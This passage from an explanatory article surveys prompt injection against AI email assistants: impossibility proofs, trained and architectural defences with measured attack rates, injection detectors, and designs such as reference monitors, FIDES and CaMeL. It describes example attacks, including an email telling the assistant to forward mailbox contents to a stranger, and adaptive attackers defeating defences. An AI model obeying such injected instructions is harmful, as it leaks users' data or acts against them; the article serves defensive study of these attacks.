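All of these restrict what the assistant can do with an email. If the tool decision cannot depend on the email, the assistant can't accept an invitation for the date the sender suggests. If the date may cross the barrier, the sender gains influence over the date. This gives the sender much less control than choosing the action would, but the developer must decide for each task which information may cross.

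Pant and colleagues also exempt role-dependent embeddings, which give a token a different vector depending on whether it belongs to instructions or data. This seems too generous given their own argument about attention, because the email's vectors still enter the mixture that leads to the tool decision. Those vectors now carry a reliable label, but the network still has to learn not to follow instructions in text labelled as data.

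### The forgeability theorem

Bhattarai and Vu, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, had made a shorter argument in February 2026. They begin with a definition of command-data separation. A trusted part of the system must class every input as a command or as data, and three conditions must hold:

- The class depends on an authenticated channel or a fixed feature of the representation, and not on what the text appears to mean.
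- The system can check the class before it executes anything, and inputs under an attacker's control cannot change it.
- No input classed as data can trigger an operation reserved for commands.

Parameterised database queries meet all of these conditions, but a typical AI agent, which reads a single stream of tokens, does not. Bhattarai and Vu prove that if only the content of the tokens and the model's own computation determine what counts as a command in such a system, any learned separator is forgeable. This means an attacker could write some text that the model would, with non-zero probability, treat as a trusted instruction.

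In the proof sketch, a separator that works from content must rely on cues in the text, such as role markers or an official tone. An attacker can write the same cues, so any boundary learned from the text can be forged. Bhattarai and Vu also apply this argument to learned filters and "guardian" models that read the same mixed stream.

Much of the argument follows from its definition of "unforgeable". If the class must not depend on the text's apparent meaning, then a separator that relies on apparent meaning is forgeable. The sketch doesn't establish the more substantial claim that a successful attack text always exists. A separator that classes everything as data is useless, but it will never mistake an email for a command. Sharing a channel with the attacker doesn't necessarily make a separator forgeable in practice either. A digital signature travels inside the message it authenticates,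 and anyone with the sender's public key can check it from the message alone, yet an attacker without the private key has practically no chance of forging it. A learned separator is vulnerable because it depends on cues that an attacker can imitate, and how well attackers can imitate them is an empirical question.

The "non-zero probability" condition is also very easy to meet. An attacker who guesses a 128-bit key at random has about a 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ chance of success. Language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability, so if the software samples from the full distribution, a forbidden tool call has a non-zero chance of appearing even after a harmless email. Taken literally, the theorem would class sound cryptography as insecure, along with the most carelessly built chatbot.

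Cryptographers accept non-zero probabilities of failure because they can bound them, given an assumption such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) find it unclear what assumption could provide such a bound for AI agents. They compare the problem to building memory protection on a no-execute bit that works only probabilistically. A monitor that blocks 99% of forbidden requests leaves 1% for an attacker to find and reuse. They consider building provable defences on such a component challenging and "perhaps impossible", and list it as an open research problem. This seems to describe the difficulty better than Bhattarai and Vu's theorem, because an injection rate of one in 10³⁸ would be acceptable, but nobody knows how to establish that rate for a language model when an attacker can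 choose the text.

Reliable labels would not be enough to meet Bhattarai and Vu's definition. Suppose trusted software strips every fake marker from an email and adds genuine markers around it. The attacker can no longer forge the boundary, so the theorem no longer applies. But the model might recognise the text as an email and follow its instructions anyway, which would break the third condition.

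Bhattarai and Vu claim only that training alone cannot provide a deterministic guarantee. They say that training can lower attack rates and that not every deployment will be compromised. Pant and colleagues likewise regard imperfect defences as worthwhile. Both papers are preprints, and neither seems to have drawn a published rebuttal. Neither gives a reason to expect any particular rate of successful attacks, whether one in three or one in a billion.

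### Filters around the model

Developers who accept that a model might obey a stranger can put a filter in front of it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) studies the limits of filters that try to stop a model from producing harmful content. The attacker in that case is the person typing the request, unlike in injection, but a filter that screens incoming email has a similar job.

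One proof establishes that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The proof rests on the cryptographic assumption that some problems take a certain amount of computation whatever method is used. If a model can use more computation on a prompt than its filter can, it may find something in the prompt that the filter has no time to find.

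The words "there exist a model" limit the result considerably. In the 2025 version, Ball and colleagues admitted that the model they constructed might behave in a contrived way. The peer-reviewed version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), defends the approach by pointing out that an outside body may have to filter models whose internals it cannot see. Such a filter would have to work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. This is a good argument against a universal filter, but the theorem does not show that a company building a filter for its own model has one of the bad cases. The paper's conclusion that external filters cannot achieve safety therefore goes further than the theorem, and Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), goes further still.

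A second theorem by Ball and colleagues concerns filters that inspect the model's output. It applies even to filters with more computing power than the model, but only where harm is hard to recognise, for instance because it depends on long-term consequences that neither the model nor the filter can work out. They note that if harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is trivial to build. The theorem therefore gives some reason to doubt a program that reads a business plan and certifies that it will cause no harm, but no reason to doubt one that checks email addresses against the user's approved list, since an unapproved address is easy to recognise.

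Ball and colleagues' result gives developers a principled reason not to expect a filter to catch everything that a model using far more computation can interpret. They observe that Llama Guard 4, one of the larger filter models, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. The result supports Raghavan and Schneier's doubts about using AI to check AI, but mainly where the checker is much weaker than the model it checks.

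In a follow-up, *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) tried to measure how much harmful output gets past filters. They tested several kinds of filter on a range of models and let the filters examine more and more candidate answers. For every model and filter, the rate of harmful output fell and then levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence of a permanent floor, because they identified harm by keywords. A harmless answer that mentions a dangerous subject could count as harmful, and no amount of filtering for real harm would remove it. They also argue that if training merely reweights a model's possible outputs, whatever was possible before remains possible. That is true, but an output can remain possible and still almost never occur, for example if its probability is 10⁻³⁰.

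Other proofs concern filters that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) gives every prompt a danger score and counts a prompt as safe if its score is below some threshold, say 1. The filter must leave safe prompts unchanged, make every other prompt safe, and be continuous, meaning that it treats similar prompts similarly. No filter can do all three if the prompts form a connected space, in which one can move smoothly from any prompt to any other. The filter must leave prompts with scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 unchanged. By continuity, it must also leave unchanged a prompt that they approach, which has a score of exactly 1 and is therefore not safe.

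Lean, a proof-checking program, has verified the mathematics, but it cannot verify the assumption that prompts form a connected space. Actual text does not, because it changes by whole characters. Bhatt and colleagues have a separate theorem for finite sets of prompts, where a rule that makes everything safe must turn some different prompts into the same one. A developer may not mind that, since it could simply mean sending a thousand dangerous prompts to one refusal. They acknowledge that the main theorem does not cover an ordinary blocklist, which is discontinuous. They also exempt training, changes to the model's architecture, output filters and human review.

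Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reached a similar conclusion by adapting Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of formal systems. NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* (2026) summarises his result as showing that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt. This can hold only for systems that remain useful, because a rule to refuse everything is a finite guardrail that no prompt defeats. Vassilev has the sensible practical aim of making new attacks cost more to find than attackers can afford. Whether a defence achieves this depends on measured attack rates and costs, which none of these proofs predicts.

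### Attacks that contain no instruction

The closest thing to a published challenge is *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026), which is even more pessimistic but rejects the separation of instructions and data as the goal. It considers an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. As with the account number on an invoice, separating instructions from data would not show whether to rely on the statement. The assistant should take the approval into account if it is genuine, but not if the sender made it up.

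To test existing filters, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which claimed some authority for the assistant to act in only one of them. Two versions of Prompt Guard, a filter from Meta that looks for injections, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is weaker evidence against the filters than the scores suggest, because Prompt Guard read only the email, and whether the assistant may act on the claim depends on what the user asked for. Without the user's request, a filter could at best learn to spot claims of authority, many of which are true.

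In another experiment, an email assistant resisted more than 99% of a fixed set of attacks. An automated attacker that varied the context of its requests, such as who seemed to be asking and on what authority, then succeeded against the same assistant 96.7% of the time. Resisting a fixed set of attacks may therefore be weak evidence that a system can resist an attacker who adapts.

Their impossibility argument is informal. For any false claim, there are circumstances in which the same words would be true and the action would be right. An assistant that has only the words must treat the two cases alike, so it will either accept some lies or reject some genuine approvals. The argument requires no assumptions about embeddings, attention or training, and it applies equally to a human secretary. That probably makes it the most secure of these arguments, but we learn the least about AI architecture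 from it. A model with separate channels for instructions and data would have the same problem until it could check the approval outside the email, for instance by asking the head of department.

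## Experiments on training or building models to tell instructions from data

Impossibility proofs don't predict how often a model will obey a stranger's email, so researchers have to measure it. They have tried defences from putting marks around the email to changing how the network reads it. Most of these stop nearly everything on a fixed list of attacks but do much worse against adaptive attacks, whose designers know the defence. One recent design does considerably better, though its developers found attacks that get past it.

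### Marks around the data

The easiest defence leaves the model unchanged. The developer puts delimiters around the email and tells the model not to obey anything between them. An attacker can write a fake closing delimiter, so some developers have the software generate a new random delimiter for each request, which attackers cannot guess. Others repeat the user's request after the email, so that the last instruction the model reads is the user's.

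*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) compared these defences on Llama 3 8B with four sets of injections. Between 17% and 33% of the injections succeeded against the undefended model, depending on the set. Ordinary delimiters reduced this to between 4% and 22%. With random sequences, the rate fell from 21% to 2% on one set but rose from 17% to 27% on a set of maths-tutoring tasks. The model therefore followed some injected instructions even when they were inside a boundary that nobody could forge. The attacks came from fixed lists, so an attacker who could experiment with the wording would probably do better.

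### Training a model to prefer the right instruction

In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy. The developer's instructions rank above the user's, and outside text such as an email ranks lowest. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues note in *SecAlign* (2024) that OpenAI used this training in GPT-4o mini. OpenAI later used it in its open model GPT-OSS-20B.

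Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, tested GPT-OSS-20B on InjecAgent, a benchmark that hides prompt injections in the results of tool calls. None of the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded. The researchers then trained a small model to rewrite the attacks, rewarding it whenever one worked. Its rewritten attacks succeeded 95% of the time on attack goals that weren't used in its training. GPT-OSS-20B's perfect score on the fixed attacks was therefore almost no guide to how well it would resist an attacker that could learn from earlier attempts.

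StruQ, an earlier method from some of the researchers behind SecAlign, combines training with stricter marking. Software puts the email in a separate section and prevents anything in the email from closing that section. The model then trains on examples with an injected instruction in the section, and learns to give the response that ignores it. Chen and colleagues report that an attack that optimised the wording of the injection still succeeded more than half the time. They suspect this is because the training showed the model the right response but never the wrong one.

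SecAlign shows it both. Suppose that the instruction is to give a recipe for the dish named in the data, and that the data consists of the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The right response, y⁺, is an omelette recipe, and the wrong one, y⁻, is a history of yoga. Let x be the whole input, π the model in training and π₀ the same model before training. SecAlign calculates

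M = log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]

and adjusts the model to reduce the loss −log σ(βM). Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the constant β controls how far the model may drift from its original behaviour. If training has doubled the probability of the recipe and halved that of the history, M = log 2 + log 2 = log 4. The loss falls as M grows, so training keeps pushing the two responses apart.

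Across five models, none of the hand-written attacks succeeded against SecAlign. Attacks with optimised wording usually succeeded less than 10% of the time. The models seemed about as useful as before.

That last finding did not hold in a harder test. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), much the same group, applied SecAlign's training method to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. The model's utility fell from 59.8% to 6.2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in which agents read text that may contain injections. SecAlign had always placed the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction, which in an agent's prompt is often the user's.

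Their revised recipe, Meta-SecAlign, puts about half of the injections at the beginning. It also uses the model's own answers as examples of right and wrong responses, whereas SecAlign used an older model's answers. Utility on AgentDojo rose to 84.5%, and the attack success rate fell from 14.7% without any defence to 1.9%. The gain in utility over the undefended model seems to be specific to this Llama model, which tended to repeat tool calls or not make them at all. Three other models lost one or two points of utility. The training also improved the model's ability to treat instructions as text. When asked to reword commands without carrying them out, the defended model succeeded 78.9% of the time and the undefended one 19.8%.

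Chen and colleagues also tested an attack that uses the model's parameters to search for a string of tokens that makes an injection work. It succeeded 98.1% of the time against the undefended 70B model and 47.1% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. They write that prompt injection "is not solved".

Researchers disagree about how much this training harms a model's performance. Two teams tested models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, with five worked examples before each question. Chen and colleagues report 67.6% for the defended model and 67.7% for the original, while Shilov and colleagues report 16.1% and 56.3%. The original model's score differs too, so the two teams must have set up the test differently. Shilov and colleagues noticed that the defended model often answered one of the worked examples instead of the real question. In a longer conversation, it wrote a pad thai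 recipe, and when the user then asked why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie, it went back to the recipe.

More worryingly, the training raised the attack success rate from 2.1% to 12.7% on LLMail, a benchmark where the user only wants a summary of some emails. The defended model made tool calls in 30% of its replies, apparently because it took the developer's description of its tools as encouragement to use them. Training on one kind of conversation can evidently teach a model rules that fail in another. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that more varied training data might well fix these faults.

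### Two representations for one word

A trained model still has to infer from context whether a word belongs to an instruction or to data. In 2024, Wu and colleagues proposed instructional segment embeddings, which supply this information directly. The network adds a learned vector to each token's embedding, with a different vector for each role, so "send" in an email has a different embedding from "send" in the developer's instructions.

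ASIDE, a design by Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees. It groups the numbers in each embedding into pairs and turns every pair (a, b) into (−b, a). If the embedding of "send" begins with (3, 1), the data version begins with (−1, 3). The rotated vector has the same length as the original but is at right angles to it, since every pair has a dot product of zero with its rotated version (here, 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0). The rotation adds no parameters, but the model needs further training to learn how to use it.

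Zverev and colleagues tried both designs on six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and compared them with versions that had only delimiters and a written explanation of them. They trained every model on about 52,000 ordinary tasks, with no examples of attacks. To measure separation, they inserted an unrelated instruction, sometimes among the instructions and sometimes in the data. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction in the first case but not the second. ASIDE raised the score by 12 to 44 percentage points over delimiters, with little loss of utility on most models. Segment embeddings made no consistent difference.

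The effect on attacks was smaller and less consistent. ASIDE lowered the average attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of injected text, but only from 45% to 36% on another with unfamiliar kinds of attack. On the second benchmark, the rate for Qwen3 8B fell from 45% to 8%, while the rate for Llama 2 7B rose from 45% to 50%.

Zverev and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell instructions from data using only the vectors inside Llama 3.1 8B. With ASIDE, the classifier made no mistakes at the first layer and stayed more accurate in later layers than with the other designs. Pant and colleagues' proof relies on trusted and untrusted vectors overlapping, and a design like this largely removes the overlap. Yet attacks still worked, so the network must sometimes have followed instructions in text that it had clearly represented as data. The label did matter, though,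 because the model obeyed injected text almost twice as often when the researchers gave that text the embeddings of instructions.

These tests involved single requests without tools. When Shilov and colleagues adapted ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B, the model mostly lost the ability to call tools and completed only 10% of the tasks in AgentDojo. That may be due more to how they adapted ASIDE and the narrow data they trained the model on than to the idea itself, but nobody seems to have shown ASIDE working in a capable agent.

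### Controlling what the model attends to

In Heads of Security, the design that Shilov and colleagues propose, the labels directly affect how the network gathers information. Each layer of a model contains many attention heads, which work in parallel and tend to specialise. Some copy earlier text, for instance, and others help the model follow instructions. The design gives every head its own set of gates, one for each combination of source and destination. Software labels each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the template that separates messages. If a head would give a token the weight eˢ before normalisation, the gate changes this to

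σ(g) eˢ,

where g is a number learned in training, so σ(g) lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that a head would divide its attention equally between the user's request and an email. With gates of 1 and 0.1, the shares become 1/1.1 and 0.1/1.1, or about 91% and 9%. Another head can leave its gates open and go on reading the email for the summary.

For Llama 3.3 70B, this adds only 46,080 numbers, and training leaves the model's 70 billion original parameters unchanged. Shilov and colleagues used the same training data as Meta-SecAlign, so the comparison is fair in that respect. In the table, the fixed attacks and the trained attackers both come from InjecAgent. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU-Pro with five worked examples.

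| Model | Defence | Fixed attacks that succeed | Success rate of the best trained attacker | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | None added | 0% | 97% | 68.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Meta-SecAlign recipe | 0% | 85% | 59.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Attention gates | 0% | 10% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None added | 16% | 99% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta-SecAlign recipe | 5% | 82% | 16.1% |
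| Llama 3.3 70B | Attention gates | 0% | 1% | 54.8% |

This is a large improvement, but 10% and 1% may understate what a better attacker could do. The attackers that did best against the gates had trained against Meta-SecAlign. Those that trained against the gates themselves did worse, probably because they succeeded too rarely to learn much.

An attacker who has the model's parameters does far better. Shilov and colleagues had an AI system refine such an attack against the gates over 50 rounds, then limited the computation for each attempt. The attack reached a 50% success rate against GPT-OSS-20B on both benchmarks they tried, but needed about three times as much computation as against the undefended model. On AgentDojo it needed about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, which a modern data-centre chip, at roughly 10¹⁵ a second, can perform in about a minute. Tripling the computation an attack needs is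 therefore not much protection for an open model, whose parameters anyone can download.

The gates also reduced Llama's utility from 33.7% to 18.3% on AgentDyn, a benchmark meant to resemble real working conditions. When asked to summarise emails and flag any injected instructions, GPT-OSS-20B flagged 11% of the instructions without the gates and 3% with them. Most heads had learned to attend less to untrusted text, but a minority had learned to attend to it more. When the researchers kept only the gates on that minority, the model flagged 28%. So a network that is better at ignoring instructions in untrusted text may also be worse at reporting them, and developers may want both abilities.

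Zhang and colleagues come closer to a hard mask, which would cut off attention to untrusted text. Their network subtracts a constant δ from the attention score whenever the assistant's or the user's tokens attend to text labelled untrusted. This multiplies the attention weight before normalisation by e^−δ, so a δ of 10 would leave about 0.005% of it. They tried the design on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. At most 0.7% of injections of the kind used in training succeeded, and at most 0.05% did on three unfamiliar sets. Two attacks that exploited the parameters of Llama 3 8B succeeded less than 2% of the time, compared with about 50% against the original model. When the researchers switched off the attention penalty in the trained Llama, 72% of the familiar injections succeeded, more than twice the rate for the original, so the penalty was clearly providing most of the protection.

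These are the lowest rates of any design here, but they come from an unusually easy version of the problem. Zhang and colleagues' dataset labels only the injected instruction as untrusted and the document around it as trusted. Software that knew which sentence was the attack could delete it. A real email assistant would have to label the whole email as untrusted, and the network would then be almost unable to read it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design suppresses legitimate text along with attacks. Their utility measure could not detect this problem because it used general requests that needed no untrusted text.

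Nobody has yet shown a network that can summarise a stranger's email and will provably never follow instructions in it. Attention gates seem the most promising approach so far, because different attention heads can treat the same text differently. But Shilov and colleagues present them as one part of a defence. The gates can't determine which sources to trust, and they don't suit tasks where the agent should follow outside instructions, such as a guide to installing software.

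### Models that check other models

A developer can use a second model to detect injections instead of changing the first. Raghavan and Schneier doubt this can work, because an injection that fools one model may also fool the other.

Zhang and colleagues measured how many injections several detectors missed on their four sets. Prompt Guard missed between 28% and 54%, while DataSentinel, a detector that trains against simulated attackers, missed at most 2.3%. This range is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI cannot check AI because, at least against fixed attacks, some of these detectors are good and others are barely useful.

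DataSentinel builds on known-answer detection, which uses the weakness that Raghavan and Schneier describe to detect injections. The software gives a detector model the email along with an instruction to repeat a secret word. If the email contains an instruction that diverts the detector, the detector doesn't repeat the word, and the software blocks the email. A clever attacker will try to write an email that lets the detector repeat the word but still misleads the main model, so here too, success against fixed attacks doesn't show that the defense will stop attackers who adapt to it.

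The miss rates also leave out false alarms, which can be a nuisance even at a fairly low rate when attacks are rare. If one email in 10,000 contains an injection and the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest emails, it will raise about 100 false alarms for each attack. Users who see that many warnings will probably stop reading them.

A detector also adds less protection if it tends to fail in the same cases as the model behind it. Suppose the model obeys 2% of injections and the detector misses 5%. If the failures are independent, 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% get through. If the detector misses every injection that the model would obey, 2% get through and the detector adds no protection. Zhang and colleagues counted every miss as a successful attack, without checking whether the main model would have obeyed it. This can understate how much the detectors help, and it leaves Raghavan and Schneier's main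 worry untested.

Judging proposed actions, as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode does, is arguably easier than judging incoming text. An attacker can reword an email in endless ways, but a command that deletes a user's files has the same effect however the attacker got the agent to propose it. The classifier still has to determine whether the user wanted the files deleted.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites adaptive attacks that defeated detectors of embedded instructions, and conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. The evidence so far is consistent with this conjecture but does not prove it. Even if it is true, a defence that attackers can evade only with great effort would still be useful.

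### What a low attack rate means

AI companies report how often prompt injections succeed against their own models in system cards, the safety documents released with each model. Outside tests make it easier to compare companies, because every model faces the same attacks. Chen and colleagues ran such tests on some older commercial models. On AgentDojo, injections succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 and 2.3% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On a benchmark that hides unrelated and mostly harmless instructions in data, the rates were 52.6% and 74.6%. Obeying instructions like these does little harm, but the high rates suggest that the models had not learned a general rule against obeying data. They may have relied on noticing when a request was dangerous or out of place.

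Shilov and colleagues tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. No fixed attack in InjecAgent succeeded, but an attacker that had practised against Luna succeeded 36% of the time. Attackers that had practised only against versions of GPT-OSS-20B succeeded at most 6% of the time. A company may therefore gain real protection by detecting and blocking anyone who practises against its model.

Any published rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts that the attacker had. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

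1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 63% in 100, and more than 99% in 500. Lowering the chance per attempt to 0.1% means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same overall chance. Sending an email costs almost nothing, so this may be a minor inconvenience. Even the same email can fail once and work later because, as Christodorescu and colleagues note, the same prompt can yield different outputs.

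Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure may be lower or higher. Suppose that 1% of an assistant's tasks are always vulnerable to a certain email and the rest never are. Sending that email 100 times during one task gives a 1% chance of success, whereas sending it once in each of 100 different tasks gives 63%. An attacker who learns from failures can do much better than the formula implies. Against GPT-OSS-20B, fixed attacks succeeded 0% of the time, while an attacker that had trained on the model succeeded 95% of the time.

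Small tests add another uncertainty. If none of 100 attacks succeeds, the usual 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so even a system with a perfect score on 100 cases may be vulnerable to repeated attacks. Larger tests lower this bound, but only for attacks like the ones in the test, and the attacker chooses what to write after the defender has finished testing. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues published attacks that adapted in this way and got past twelve published defences.

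Lowering the attack success rate is still useful. If someone sends the same malicious email to 100,000 assistants, a success rate of 1% means 1,000 victims and a rate of 0.01% means ten. Researchers can also use measured rates to compare two defences, if both face attackers with the same knowledge and budget. But an attacker with one valuable target needs to succeed only once. A developer who lets an assistant move that target's money has to consider what happens after the model obeys a malicious email, even if it rarely does.

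## Proofs of integrity for systems built around an untrusted model

An email assistant can be safe from some attacks even if its model would obey instructions in any email it read. Ordinary software carries out the model's tool calls, and if that software is simple enough to analyse, its designers can prove that certain actions never happen, whatever the model writes. Some of these proofs are very strong, but they depend on people labelling data correctly and writing sensible policies, and they don't show that anything the assistant writes is true.

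### A gate in front of every action

Operating systems have long run untrusted programs. When a program tries to open a file, the system checks the program's permissions, not the purpose of the request. James Anderson set out the general idea, called a reference monitor, in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor is a small trusted program that checks every sensitive action and that the programs it controls cannot alter.

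The program that checks proposed actions in Bhattarai and Vu's design is a reference monitor. It calculates

σ(a, p, c) = allow or deny,

where a is an action from a fixed list, p its parameters, and c the context, such as who the user is and what labels the data has. The calculation involves no language model, so persuasive wording has no effect on it. Their theorem assumes that the developers have implemented σ correctly and that every action passes through the monitor. No sequence of model outputs can then cause an action that is missing from the list or that σ denies.

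The theorem follows almost immediately from its assumptions, since only the monitor can act and it never carries out an action it has denied. It is still useful because developers only have to check that a parser, a policy and some tool software are correct, and can ignore the model's billions of parameters.

An attacker who controls everything the model writes can still choose any action the policy allows, and the policy may allow many. For example, a useful assistant must be able to send files to the user's colleagues. If σ depends only on the action and its parameters, it gives the same result whether the user or a stranger asked to send Alice the budget. Its input must also include who influenced the proposal. One of Bhattarai and Vu's sample policies blocks reads of confidential data without the user's confirmation if the most recent input was untrusted. That isn't quite enough, because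 untrusted text stays in the context after newer input arrives.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them through every computation. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft.

Every message, tool result and tool argument in FIDES has a label, T for trusted or U for untrusted. The label of a combination is the join of the labels of its parts, written ⊔:

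T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U.

Combined data is labeled untrusted (U) if any part of it is untrusted, and trusted (T) otherwise. When something new enters the model's context, the context's label becomes the join of its old label and the new item's label. The label can therefore change from T to U but never back, as in Biba's low-water mark policy.

FIDES gives the model's reply the same label as the context. This rule is deliberately pessimistic because nobody can reliably tell which sentences in the context influenced which words of the reply. If any of the context is untrusted, FIDES treats the whole reply as untrusted.

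FIDES checks a policy just before each tool call. The call has a label, which comes from the context in which the model decided to make it, and each argument has its own label. For a tool that sends messages, Costa and colleagues suggest a policy that requires the call and the recipient to be labeled T (trusted) but allows the message text to be labeled U (untrusted).

### The Project X request

Suppose a user asks the assistant to "summarise my emails on Project X and send the summary to my manager". One of the emails is from a stranger and contains an instruction for the assistant to send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. The manager's address comes from a company directory that the developer has labelled T.

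In the simplest version of the system, the emails go straight into the model's context, which becomes U. If the model follows the stranger's instruction and generates a call to send the top email, that call is also U, so the policy blocks it. FIDES doesn't have to identify the instruction as an attack. But it also blocks the call to send the summary to the manager, because the model generates that call in the same context.

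FIDES avoids this by hiding the emails from the model. Before a tool result enters the context, the software compares the result's label with the context's. If the result would change the context from T to U, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, say `#emails`. It can do this for part of a result, so the model might see an email's date but a variable name in place of the body. The model can pass the name to a tool, and the software substitutes the contents just before the call.

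FIDES uses a second, quarantined model, which has no tools, to read and summarise the emails. The main model supplies a question and the names of some variables, and the software stores the answer in a new variable, `#summary`. This variable is also labelled U, because the quarantined model wrote the answer after reading U data. The table shows the context's label at each step.

| Step | If the emails enter the context | If a variable hides them |
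|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | T | T |
| The main model asks to read the Project X emails | T (allowed) | T (allowed) |
| The emails arrive with the label U | U | T |
| The main model or the quarantined model writes the summary | U | T |
| The main model asks to send the summary to the manager | U (refused) | T (allowed) |
| The main model asks to send the top email to the stranger | U (refused) | Does not arise, because the main model has not read the stranger's sentence |

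When the emails stay in the variable `#emails`, the call that sends the summary and the manager's address are both trusted. Only the summary's text is untrusted, which the policy permits. The main model can read the variable's contents, but its context then becomes untrusted and the software blocks any message it tries to send.

The stranger's sentence still reaches the quarantined model, which may well follow it. Since that model has no tools, the worst it can do is write a bad summary. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email containing a request for an empty summary. The developer could also require the text of outgoing messages to be T, but then the assistant could never send anyone a summary of untrusted emails.

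A hijacked summary could also include something from another Project X email that the manager shouldn't see. FIDES has separate confidentiality labels, which can list the people allowed to read a piece of data. When the system combines data, only people on every list may read the result. If the user, the manager and Alice may read one email, and the user, the manager and Bob may read another, only the user and the manager may read a summary of both.

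Costa and colleagues suggest inferring these lists from each email's sender and recipients. A strict policy would then stop the user from telling the manager about any email the manager hadn't received, which would make the summary much less useful. They also describe a looser policy that allows the disclosure if the decision to send came from a trusted context, since the user presumably intended it.

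### When the next step depends on an email

The Project X request works well with hidden variables because the same sequence of tool calls is right whatever the emails contain. Costa and colleagues call such a task data independent. If S(d) is the set of action sequences that complete the task when the stored data is d, the task is data independent when some sequence belongs to S(d) for every possible d:

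⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅.

Many ordinary requests don't have this property. A user might ask the assistant to read the latest three emails and create a calendar event if one of them proposes a meeting. The main model needs information from the emails to decide what to do, but if it reads them, the context becomes U and a strict policy blocks it from creating the event.

FIDES solves this by letting very small answers through. The main model asks the quarantined model whether any email proposes a meeting, and restricts the answer to yes or no. The software enforces this through constrained decoding, which removes every token that would break the required format before choosing the next one, so even a completely hijacked model can answer only yes or no. The main model reads the answer and, if it is yes, has the quarantined model put the meeting details in another hidden variable, which goes to the calendar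 tool.

The answer is still untrusted, so FIDES adds the answer's type to its label. A policy can then allow an important tool call when the context contains an untrusted yes or no, but not when it contains untrusted text. A stranger could still make the assistant create a pointless event, but could not use a single yes or no to pass an instruction to the main model.

An answer with n options carries at most log₂ n bits of the stranger's influence, which is 1 bit for yes or no and 3 bits for eight options. Whether this is acceptable depends on the question. One bit can do real damage if the question is whether to pay an invoice. An agent that asks 100 yes-or-no questions about the same email may give the sender up to 100 bits.

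Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking satisfies a confidentiality property called explicit secrecy, treating the model as a deterministic function. This property means that, along any given sequence of steps, secret data cannot flow directly into places that an attacker can observe. The proof doesn't cover what an attacker can infer from the sequence itself. For example, if an agent visits one website when a merger is going ahead and another when it isn't, the websites' owners may learn about the merger from the visit alone. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because they think that preventing them would be too restrictive. An agent that had read a secret could then hardly use any tool with publicly visible effects.

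### Planning before reading

FIDES's use of two models comes from the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In the original pattern, the privileged model, which plans and calls tools, never reads untrusted text.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, has the privileged model write a complete program from the user's request before the system fetches any email. For Project X, the program might be:

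```
emails = search_emails("Project X")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these emails", emails)
send_email(manager, summary)
```

An interpreter then runs the program. The program is already fixed when the stranger's email arrives, so the email can't add a step, but it can still supply a bad value. If the program took the manager's address from the signature of an email, a stranger who faked the signature could receive the summary. CaMeL's interpreter therefore tags each value with its source and checks the tags against a policy before it runs a sensitive tool.

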